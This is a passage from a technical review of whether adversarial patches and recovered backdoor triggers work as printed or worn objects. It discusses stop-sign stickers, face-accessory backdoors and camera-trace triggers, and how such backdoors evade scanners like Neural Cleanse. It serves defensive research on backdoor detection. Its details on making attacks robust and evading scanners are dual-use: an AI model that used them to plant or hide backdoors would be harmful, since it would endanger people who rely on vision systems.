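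Most of the 30 distances are less than 1, so multiplying them can give a very small score. If they were typically 0.6, the score would be about 0.0000002, too small to influence the search much unless the implementation rescales it. Sharif and colleagues also corrected for the printer's colour errors directly. They recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, then requested whichever one came out closest to the colour they wanted. In a newer version of this correction, *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, trains a small neural network on a colour chart and a photograph of its print, so that the search can work with colours as the camera will record them.

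The other penalty is a form of total variation, the measure of scatter described earlier, applied to the colours of the printed pattern. Sharif and colleagues include it because noise makes a camera unlikely to record extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately. The non-printability score, by contrast, depends only on the pixels' colours, not their arrangement.

Total variation favours gradual changes of colour, but a pattern can also be coarse and have sharp edges. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) groups the pixels of a patch into clusters of uniform colour during the search. The clusters survive rescaling better than fine detail because they have fewer boundaries where colours can mix. The patches were meant to hide people from a detector whose average precision was 100% on unaltered images. An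 established patch design reduced it to 25%, and two clustered patches reduced it to 22% and 16%. Applying the clustering to a finished patch instead reduced it only to 31%. Merging the scattered pixels of a recovered trigger into blocks may likewise weaken it, so a defender should rerun the search with the clustering included.

Bagley and colleagues also displayed their patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 m and from various angles. The clustered patches did better than the established design in most positions. But the results jumped erratically between neighbouring distances, so a test at one distance is a poor guide to performance at the next.

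### Averaging over random views

The most widely used remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It changes the search so that the pattern has to work on average over many random views:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image or surface pattern, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the target label and $t$ a random change of view from a chosen range $T$. The function $d$ measures the visible difference between $x$ and $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each step of the search averages the gradients over a fresh sample of views. Trigger inversion can do the same by randomly shifting, rotating and recolouring the candidate trigger before stamping it on the images.

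For objects they planned to 3D-print, Athalye and colleagues scaled the light by 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3, added camera noise, and rendered the object from any angle. The colours of the prints were visibly wrong, but the ranges were wide enough to allow for this. The classifier labelled a printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100.

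A pattern that works on many images may still fail from other viewpoints. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were no more robust to changes of view than perturbations made for one image. Neural Cleanse averages over images but not over views, so a trigger's high success rate on digitally stamped images does not predict how well it will work from another angle, as rotation tests by Tao and colleagues showed.

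Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, show what averaging does to the gradient when the views differ only by small shifts. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight given to a shift of $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, the averaged gradient is approximately

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla J\big)=W*\nabla J$$

where $\nabla J$ is the gradient for the unshifted image, $T_{-i,-j}$ moves it back by the same amount and $W*$ means blurring it with the weights. The search therefore follows a blurred version of the gradient, in which isolated peaks are lower and broad areas change little.

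The same strip of pixels shows the effect on a mask. Suppose the pattern is equally likely to land in the correct place, one pixel to the left or one pixel to the right, and pixels beyond the strip have no effect. Each pixel's average gain is then the mean of its own gain and its two neighbours' gains.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original gain | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
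| Cheapest mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 2.43 |
| Average gain | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 | |
| Cheapest mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 4.27 |

The gaps have closed, although the loss does not penalise them. The mask has also grown by about three quarters, because no pixel is now as useful as the best ones were before. Athalye and colleagues likewise report that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image.

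The approximation depends on the gradient at each point in the frame staying nearly the same when the image shifts by a few pixels, which Dong and colleagues assume for shifts of up to ten. If the gradient moved with the image, shifting the gradient back would undo the movement and there would be no blurring. The assumption is more natural for a sticker placed in slightly different positions on the same object, because most of the scene then stays where it was.

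Averaging also protects only against the changes included in the range, and if the range is too wide, there may be no pattern that works across it. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that these methods improve how attackers produce a patch but do not show how well one fixed patch will work in a real scene, where its effect depends on the camera's path, the distance and the surroundings.

### How large separate pieces have to be

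Scattering a trigger's pieces makes it harder to realise physically, but it can still work if each piece is large enough to survive the camera. A square piece aligned with the pixel grid always covers at least one whole pixel if it is at least two camera pixels wide. For the 75 cm sign, that means 4.7 cm if the sign spans 32 camera pixels and 9.4 cm if it spans 16. Blur and rotation raise these minimums somewhat. Several separate 10 cm stickers could therefore work where isolated dots covering the same total area would fail. Eykholt and colleagues fooled sign classifiers with separate black and white stickers.

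Their procedure also makes use of a scattered result. They first search over the whole surface of the sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the changes where the classifier is most sensitive. They use that pattern only to decide where to put larger, solid shapes, then run a second search for the colours inside those shapes. An attacker could treat the scattered output of a backdoor scanner in the same way, so a defender who wants to rule out a physical version has to try this second search too.

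## Have adversarial patches and recovered triggers worked as real objects?

Researchers have printed adversarial patches many times, and some fooled a classifier in every photograph taken. Patches have worked much less well on unfamiliar systems or in realistic light. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that involved printing and photographing a trigger recovered by a backdoor scanner.

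### The toaster patch

Brown and colleagues printed one of their patches with a standard colour printer and put the printout on a table beside a banana. The ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

These percentages are the model's confidence in two photographs, not success rates. To measure success rates, the researchers digitally pasted patches at random positions on 400 test images for each patch size. An ordinary picture of a toaster was much less successful in those tests, so the patch did more than add a toaster to the scene. The physical experiment was only a demonstration, with photographs and a video but no measured success rate.

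The patch also had an advantage because the researchers had optimised it on five classifiers that included its target, VGG16. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app from another developer, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggest it did poorly because they had not adapted it to the printer. Another possible cause is that they had not optimised it on the app's model, and they did not test the two causes separately.

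### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues trained two small classifiers, one on 17 types of US road sign and one on German signs, with US stop signs substituted for the German stop signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at 1.5 to 12 m and up to 60 degrees from straight on. They counted a photograph as a success only if the classifier gave the label they had chosen and had recognised the unaltered sign from the same position.

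For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 76 m from the sign and drove past it at up to 32 km/h. They classified every tenth frame.

| Printed object | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Poster covering a whole stop sign | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | US signs | Stop | 11 of 15 | not given |
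| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not given |
| Black and white abstract stickers | US signs | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

Covering part of a sign with anything may stop a classifier from recognising it, but is unlikely to make it answer "speed limit 45" every time. Errors that match a chosen label are therefore stronger evidence than a count of arbitrary errors would be.

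Some successes were narrow. At 1.5 m and 45 degrees, the US classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The graffiti stickers worked in every photograph from 4.5 to 12 m, and all five of their failures occurred at 3 m or closer, so a test at close range alone would have underestimated them.

The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the altered signs matched the clean ones. When they later used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in an average of 70% of cases on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The US classifier gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% of cases, and the German one did so in 100%.

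A single sticker also worked on Inception-v3, a larger standard image classifier, which labelled a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14. The researchers tested these smaller objects at shorter distances, up to about 6 m for the microwave and 80 cm for the mug.

### From a cropped sign to a whole car

A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it, and a pattern that fools the classifier may not fool the detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection to the stop-sign attack. According to Li and colleagues, it showed that the detectors of the time resisted the original stickers. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool detectors.

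*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions, although the researchers had no access to its model.

Success on one system was a poor predictor of success on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading US brands with stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they optimised the stickers on publicly available models and hoped the effect would carry over.

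Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the attacks averaged 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. Faulty copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because on the original papers' own test models the copies succeeded on 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of attempts, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

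One likely cause lies outside the image model. The researchers found that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign at every moment when the system might detect it. If there were 20 such moments and the sticker had an independent 90% chance of working at each, it would hide the sign throughout in only 12% of passes. A fake sign benefits from this memory because the system only has to detect it once. With an independent 10% chance of fooling the detector at each of 20 moments, it would register at least once in 88% of passes.

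Real video frames are not independent, so these percentages only illustrate the effect. But when the researchers included this memory in their success measure, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% scored 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model. A high success rate on separate photographs therefore does not show that a patch would mislead a working car. Likewise, if a patch fails to hide a sign from a car, the cause may be this memory and not a weakness in the printed pattern.

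### Simulations with realistic light and perspective

Physical tests are slow, so most use few objects and places. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a larger test by adding patches digitally to 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, they estimated the perspective and the lighting, then adjusted the patch to match. The lighting adjustment is

$$P' = \alpha P+\beta$$

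where $P$ is a colour value in the patch, $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. On a shaded sign with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, black (0) becomes 0.1 and white (1) becomes 0.6, so the patch keeps only half its contrast.

The researchers checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. In each pair, they added a digital patch to the photograph of the unpatched sign and compared it with the real patch. The average error in corner position was 1.13, compared with 1.72 for a simpler method that only moved and resized the patch. The results support the simulation's geometry and colours, but the researchers did not compare how detectors responded to real and simulated patches.

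The table gives attack success rates against three ordinary detectors on a version of the benchmark that groups signs by shape and size. The synthetic test, typical of earlier research, pasted a drawing of a sign onto a background photograph. An attack succeeded if a detector missed or misclassified a sign it had previously recognised.

| Patches on the sign | Synthetic signs | Real signs in street photographs |
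|---|---:|---:|
| One, 25 by 25 cm | 57–89% | 28–39% |
| One, 25 by 51 cm | 73–91% | 38–56% |
| Two, each 25 by 51 cm | 96–100% | 82–86% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. This holds for the smaller patches, but the two large ones succeeded on more than four fifths of signs. These large patches are about the size used in earlier stop-sign attacks, and anyone looking at the sign would notice them.

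Lighting had a larger effect than perspective. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on one detector and 14 on another. The usual remedy, averaging over random colour changes and noise during the search for the patch, hardly affected the result. Stronger attacks may have been possible, however, because the researchers optimised each patch on only 5 or 50 images and reserved most of their photographs for testing.

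They also retrained the detectors on images with adversarial patches. The smallest patch then succeeded on 0.1% to 13% of signs and the two large ones on 4% to 64%, depending on the detector. These results apply to the detectors tested, and a classifier given a neatly cropped sign may behave differently.

A more recent simulation, *AdvScene*, reconstructs a real scene digitally and tests one fixed patch under controlled changes of view. This is closer to a camera moving past a sticker that is already in place. It still cannot reveal printing or camera errors that the reconstruction does not reproduce.

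### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent physical tests have mostly involved object detectors, with mixed results. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches 24 cm wide hid the people wearing them at a range of distances and angles. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports high success rates in two experiments. In one, the researchers photographed printed images that already contained patches. In the other, they placed printed patches in real scenes. The second experiment is much better evidence, because printing the whole image also fixes the background and the patch's position.

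Attackers have had more difficulty with aerial views. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports tests of printed patches on and around vehicles, photographed from a building at about 40 m and a drone at about 60 m. The tests included sun and shade, and both parked and moving vehicles. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* describes the resulting gap between digital and physical effectiveness as large.

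Scale probably explains part of this difference. The decal study calculates how much detail reaches the camera when each pixel covers 5.6 cm on the ground. At that resolution, a decal 2 m wide spans about 36 pixels, while a 24 cm patch like those worn by pedestrians would span about four.

The decal study compared each attack with a control of the same size to separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of simply putting something on the vehicle. In simulation, the optimised pattern increased the success rate against detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control, so most of the apparent success came from the presence of an object. The study's physical test was too small to show whether the attack survived printing.

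Bagley and colleagues included a black screen and a screen of random noise in their physical tests for the same reason. They criticise earlier studies for reporting isolated successes, which do not show where a patch stops working. Brown and colleagues' photographs of the toaster patch are open to this criticism. The stop-sign study is less open to it because it reported results for each distance and angle separately.

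### Recovered triggers have no printed test

The patches in these experiments were designed for the physical world, or at least for varied positions and views, unlike the triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse or ABS. Experiments with real objects as planted triggers, such as those in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), don't show whether recovered triggers would work as real objects either, because the attackers chose the objects and trained the models to respond to them.

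The closest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, whose mask-free search produced triggers with far fewer pixels. They write that Neural Cleanse triggers "cannot be easily applied in physical attacks" and call their own more suitable. They base both claims on the number and strength of the altered pixels and on tests with rotated or resized image files. They report no printed trigger in the paper or its appendices.

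The first claim has better support than the second. If a trigger fails when software rotates the image by 2 degrees, a printed copy will probably fail too, because people rarely hold a camera that steadily and printing adds its own errors. But a trigger that survives digital rotation may still fail in print, because the tests did not vary the lighting, which had the largest effect in REAP, or include printing errors or camera blur.

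The rotation tests also used triggers from a clean ImageNet model. A trigger recovered from a backdoored model may be much more compact, like those Neural Cleanse found when the original trigger was a white square in a fixed corner. Some of these might work in print, at least if the camera's framing kept them in the right part of the image. The tests therefore do not show that recovered triggers in general cannot work as real objects.

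Evaluations of scanners usually don't show whether the recovered triggers would work as real objects. *Gradient Shaping* (2023), which presents a way to make planted triggers harder to recover, tested four search methods, including Neural Cleanse, TABOR and the mask-free search. The recovered triggers overlapped the planted ones by about 10% to 60% for ordinary attacks, and by less than 20% with the new technique. The paper argues that researchers should also measure the attack success rate, because a pattern that resembles the planted trigger may not have the same effect. Both measures can be calculated from image files, so a high score on either does not show that a printed copy would work.

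The best triggers to print may come from models without a planted backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a clean VGG16 model had a compact trigger that altered about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image. When they added it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the model assigned the target label to 93.82% of them. The trigger planted in another ImageNet model altered about 48 by 48 pixels, almost five times the area.

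The smaller pattern would be large enough to print, since 22 pixels correspond to about 7.4 cm on a 75 cm sign that fills the image. But its success rate was measured by adding the pattern to image files, which does not show whether it would still work from a different angle or in different light. Toaster patches were more likely to work in print because the search that produced them had already varied their position, size and rotation.

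### From a scattered pattern to a sticker

The stop-sign experiment shows how someone might use a scattered pattern without printing it. Eykholt and colleagues first ran a search with an L1 penalty and used the result only to decide where to put the stickers. Their second search used an L2 penalty, which does not favour a few isolated pixels as strongly, and a penalty for unprintable colours.

These later steps determined the shapes and colours of the printed stickers, so the stickers' success is not evidence that the first pattern would have worked in print. It is also unclear how much the first search helped. Eykholt and colleagues say that the stickers' position affected the result, but they do not report success rates for the same shapes placed elsewhere on the sign.

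Their first search also suited physical objects better than Neural Cleanse does. It used photographs taken from different distances and angles, with digital changes in brightness and position. It was restricted to the sign, whereas Neural Cleanse can place pixels on the background, where they don't help in deciding where to put a sticker.

If a defender ran such a second search from a recovered trigger and the resulting sticker worked in photographs, that would show the model has a physical weakness. The scanner's original pattern might still not be realisable, and the model might not contain a backdoor, since Eykholt and colleagues achieved the same result on classifiers that nobody had tampered with. To test whether the scan helped, the defender would have to compare the sticker with one of the same size, optimised the same way but placed without using the recovered trigger.

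## Do scanners find triggers that are real objects?

An attacker can choose a real object as the backdoor trigger before training the model. Such a trigger is physically realisable from the start, but detecting it is difficult. In two studies that used photographed objects as triggers, Neural Cleanse detected only about one in six of the backdoored models.

### A Post-it note on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues planted their road-sign backdoor in a detector that finds US signs in a photograph and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. They digitally pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of stop signs in the training images and changed the label to "speed limit". They scaled the square to the size of each sign but could not match the sign's angle. The backdoored detector classified 90% of stop signs with the digital square as speed limit signs.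 A detector trained on unaltered images still recognised 81% of these signs as stop signs, so the square had little effect without the backdoor.

The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A trigger planted with image editing can work as a real object, though the paper shows only one photograph, and 95% is the model's confidence for that image, not a success rate. The experiment did not test scanners, since Neural Cleanse appeared two years later.

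### Objects worn on the face

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, by Emily Wenger and colleagues, describes a much larger test, in which ten volunteers posed with and without seven everyday objects, indoors and outdoors. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 included one of the objects. For each object, the researchers labelled some of the photographs containing it as a chosen target person and added them to the training set, where they made up 25% of the images. They used this set to adapt three networks already trained on other data to recognise faces, and repeated the attack with each of the ten volunteers as the target.

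The table gives the average attack success rate on each network and the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged. The networks classify each image as one of ten people, so a useless trigger would have a success rate of about 10%.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 60% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 10% |
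| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 30% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | not tested |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers. The backdoors still worked when images were blurred, compressed or made noisy, and the bandana succeeded on 95% of faces in video that the researchers shot with another phone in a new setting. In a smaller test that used objects such as mugs and laptops instead of faces, a smiley sticker succeeded more than 90% of the time once it appeared in a tenth of the training images.

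The earrings were the least effective trigger, apparently because they hang beside the face. On VGG16, digitally moving the earring to the middle of the face raised its success rate from 69% to 99%. Moving the other triggers to the neck lowered their success rates, from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses.

The effect of position was less clear on the other networks. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck still succeeded every time, but accuracy on clean photographs fell to 82%. The researchers think a model in this situation starts to associate ordinary facial features with the target person, so it may have mislabelled some of the faces even without the sunglasses.

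### How the defences performed

Neural Cleanse flagged an average of 17% of the models across the six objects tested, and none of the models whose trigger was the bandana or either of the two tattoos. The models had only ten labels, which gave the outlier test few mask sizes to compare. The published rates cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how often Neural Cleanse would have flagged a clean one. The researchers did not test ABS because the only version available to them worked only on CIFAR-10 models.

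The other three defences look for suspicious images instead of suspicious models:

- Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers among the network's responses to the training images, found 41% to 45% of the poisoned ones. Removing the flagged images and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.
- Activation clustering found 41% to 54% of the poisoned images, but its false positive rate was 58% to 74%.
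- STRIP, which blends each incoming image with clean ones, found 11% to 41% of the images with a trigger when the researchers allowed it a 5% false positive rate. A worn object fades in the blend more than a bright digital pattern does.

The first two defences assume that images with a trigger produce different internal responses from clean ones. When the trigger was a worn object, the responses to triggered and clean images had correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. The researchers suggest that a real object may resemble features the network already uses for clean images.

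In the road-sign detector, by contrast, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present. A scanner that examines neurons, such as ABS, might therefore do better on that model than on the face models. It might also succeed on the face models, since a high correlation across a whole layer does not rule out a few neurons that respond only to the trigger.

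Newer scanners may do better than Neural Cleanse, but the scanner tests from 2025 and 2026 described earlier include no results for photographed trigger objects. Reese and colleagues based their favourable view of trigger inversion on TrojAI's competitive rounds. In the early image rounds, the triggers were polygons and colour filters that the organisers added digitally, so good results there do not show that a scanner would detect a bandana used as a trigger.

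### Why a fixed mask struggles with a worn object

Neural Cleanse stamps one pattern at the same coordinates on every image, but a worn object moves with the face. Suppose a pair of sunglasses covers an area 120 pixels wide and 30 high (3,600 pixels) in a 224 by 224 image. Suppose also that the eyes can be up to 22 pixels from their usual place in any direction, about the largest shift that the face study applied to its training images. A mask that covered the sunglasses' area at every such position would need to be 164 pixels wide and 74 high (12,136 pixels), which is more than three times the area of the sunglasses and nearly a quarter of the image.

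The model may still respond to sunglasses that sit slightly too high or too low, so a pattern stamped in one position might work on many faces. But Neural Cleanse requires success on 99% of images. If a correctly sized pattern misses the eyes too often, the search has to enlarge it or find something else. The object's angle, apparent size and shadows also change between photographs, while the stamped pattern has one set of colours. Searching for a polygon would produce a solid shape, but the scanner would still have to place it correctly on each face.

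However, trigger inversion can still recover a trigger that varies only in position. ABS recovered good copies of patches from models that responded to them anywhere in the image. Those patches always looked the same and worked regardless of what they covered, so a copy at any fixed position would be enough.

Large objects cause a further problem, because the shortcut argument predicts an unusually small mask only if the planted trigger is small. The results for the dot stickers and the bandana fit this explanation, but Neural Cleanse never detected the tattoos, even though they were about as small as the earrings. The study did not vary size, contrast and position separately, so it does not show which of them mattered most.

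A defender could adapt the search to faces by locating the eyes in each photograph and placing the candidate trigger relative to them, while randomly varying its size, angle and brightness. This would remove some of the mismatch, but the defender would still have to guess where on the body or in the scene the attacker's object belongs.

### Triggers that move or change after training

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a trigger has to match the one used in training. They used a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels, placed in a fixed position on CIFAR-10 images. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also made the success rate fall sharply, but brightening them had little effect.

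An attacker can avoid this weakness by varying the trigger during training. Each time a poisoned image comes up, the attacker applies a random transformation $T$, with settings $\theta$, and trains the model on the result:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}\cup T_\theta(D_{\text{poisoned}})}\;\ell\big(y,f_w(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $D_{\text{clean}}$ for the ordinary training images and $D_{\text{poisoned}}$ for the stamped images with the target label. This applies expectation over transformation to the model's training, whereas designers of adversarial patches apply it to the pattern.

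*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper on the same work, compared models given ordinary and varied training. The transformations were a left-right flip and a slight shrinking of the image, with a randomly placed black border filling the space. The table gives attack success rates on a VGG-19 network, with ordinary training before the slash and varied training after it.

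| Attack | Image unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets square | 100% / 100% | 1% / 100% | 23% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
| Blended pattern | 100% / 100% | 1% / 100% | 41% / 100% | 2% / 99% |
| Clean-label attack | 96% / 86% | 96% / 86% | 67% / 97% | 4% / 91% |

Flipping had no effect on the clean-label attack because its trigger is symmetrical. The varied training used the same kinds of transformation as the test, so the high rates after the slash do not measure how the models would respond to other changes, such as a new angle or different light.

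Li and colleagues also printed some stamped CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The model with varied training gave the target label for every photograph they show, while the ordinary BadNets model failed. They give no count. They also printed the whole image, which is an easier test than putting a sticker on a real object.

When Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair the models with fixed triggers, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.4% or less in every case. But a fixed trigger of this kind stops working when it moves by a few pixels, so it would be nearly useless in front of a camera. An attacker who wants a physical trigger has good reason to vary it in training, and this variation also removes the fixed position that makes the trigger easy for a mask search to find.

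### Objects already present in public photographs

An attacker may be able to avoid the work of taking thousands of photographs by using existing ones. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections, for objects that often appear beside other objects. If jeans appear in many photographs of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, an attacker can make jeans the trigger by relabelling the photographs that include jeans. Despite the paper's title, these backdoors are planted, since the photographs occur naturally but somebody has to change their labels.

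The search treats the dataset as a network. Each point is a kind of object, and each link shows how many photographs contain both of the objects it connects. Well-connected objects are candidate triggers. For each candidate, the method picks classes that seldom appear together, since the model might otherwise learn to associate the target label with the wrong object. Besides jeans, the triggers it found included wheels, chairs, doormats and chain-link fences.

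These backdoors were less reliable than those triggered by worn objects. The triggers succeeded on an average of 68% of images for Open Images and 58% for ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images was also lower than for models trained without a backdoor, by 7 percentage points for Open Images and 11 for ImageNet. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16% of the models. Its 99% threshold may be part of the problem. If real jeans produce the target label in only two thirds of photographs, even a perfect copy of them would probably fall below the threshold, and the search would have to find a stronger and perhaps larger pattern. Jeans also vary in colour and pose, so no single arrangement of pixels represents them all.

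An attacker can also generate the photographs. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses a language model to choose a suitable object, an image generator to add it to each training picture, and a third model to check the result. The object looks different in every picture, and the attacker can later activate the backdoor with a real object of the same kind.

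### One particular phone as the trigger

In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained a model to give the target label for any photograph taken with one particular phone. Every camera leaves faint traces in its pictures, from defects in the sensor and from the way its software fills in colours and compresses the file. The chosen phone's traces act as the trigger, so nothing is added to the scene or the image file. To plant the backdoor, the attacker relabels the training photographs from that phone without changing their pixels.

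Ordinary networks had trouble learning the faint traces that a phone leaves in its photographs. Guo, Zhong and colleagues therefore first trained a network to recognise the phone, then built its trace-detecting layers into a second, backdoored network. Finally, they trained a standard network to imitate the second one. They took 21,500 photographs with ten phones. On four standard network designs, the backdoor succeeded on 91% to 99.8% of photographs from the chosen phone, and accuracy on other photographs stayed within 1.4 percentage points of a clean model's.

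Neural Cleanse flagged none of the standard networks tested, although it flagged models with an ordinary BadNets trigger under the same conditions. However, Guo, Zhong and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 instead of the usual 2. They count an intermediate network with an anomaly index of 2.1 as a successful evasion, but the original rule would have flagged it. The standard networks scored lower than the intermediate ones.

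When the trigger is the traces a camera leaves in its images, a mask search has no visible pattern to recover. At best, it could imitate those traces with faint changes over the whole image, which the size penalty discourages. The attack is also limited in practice because the attacker must choose the camera. That is easy when people upload their own photographs, but a sign classifier in a car receives images only from the car's camera.

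### Trying candidate objects directly

A defender can test real objects instead of searching over pixels. Wenger and colleagues knew of only one defence designed for physical triggers, a method for face recognition that Raj, Pal and Arora published in 2021. It takes a fixed list of wearable accessories and, for each accessory and label, measures the cross-entropy loss for that label on faces wearing the accessory. A very low loss means that the model assigns that label to most faces with the accessory. Any trigger the method finds is physically realisable because the list contains only real objects.

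The list may not need to contain the attacker's exact object. In the face study, the researchers tested 26 other accessories on the models with the bandana backdoor, and more than half of the accessories activated the backdoor more than half of the time. Headbands and hats were especially effective, so a defender who hadn't thought of bandanas could have found the backdoor by testing the models on photos of people in hats.

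The sunglasses backdoor was much narrower. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it, apparently because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. An attacker can deliberately narrow a trigger by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects to the training data. Adding photographs of five other bandanas greatly reduced accidental activations but did not eliminate them.
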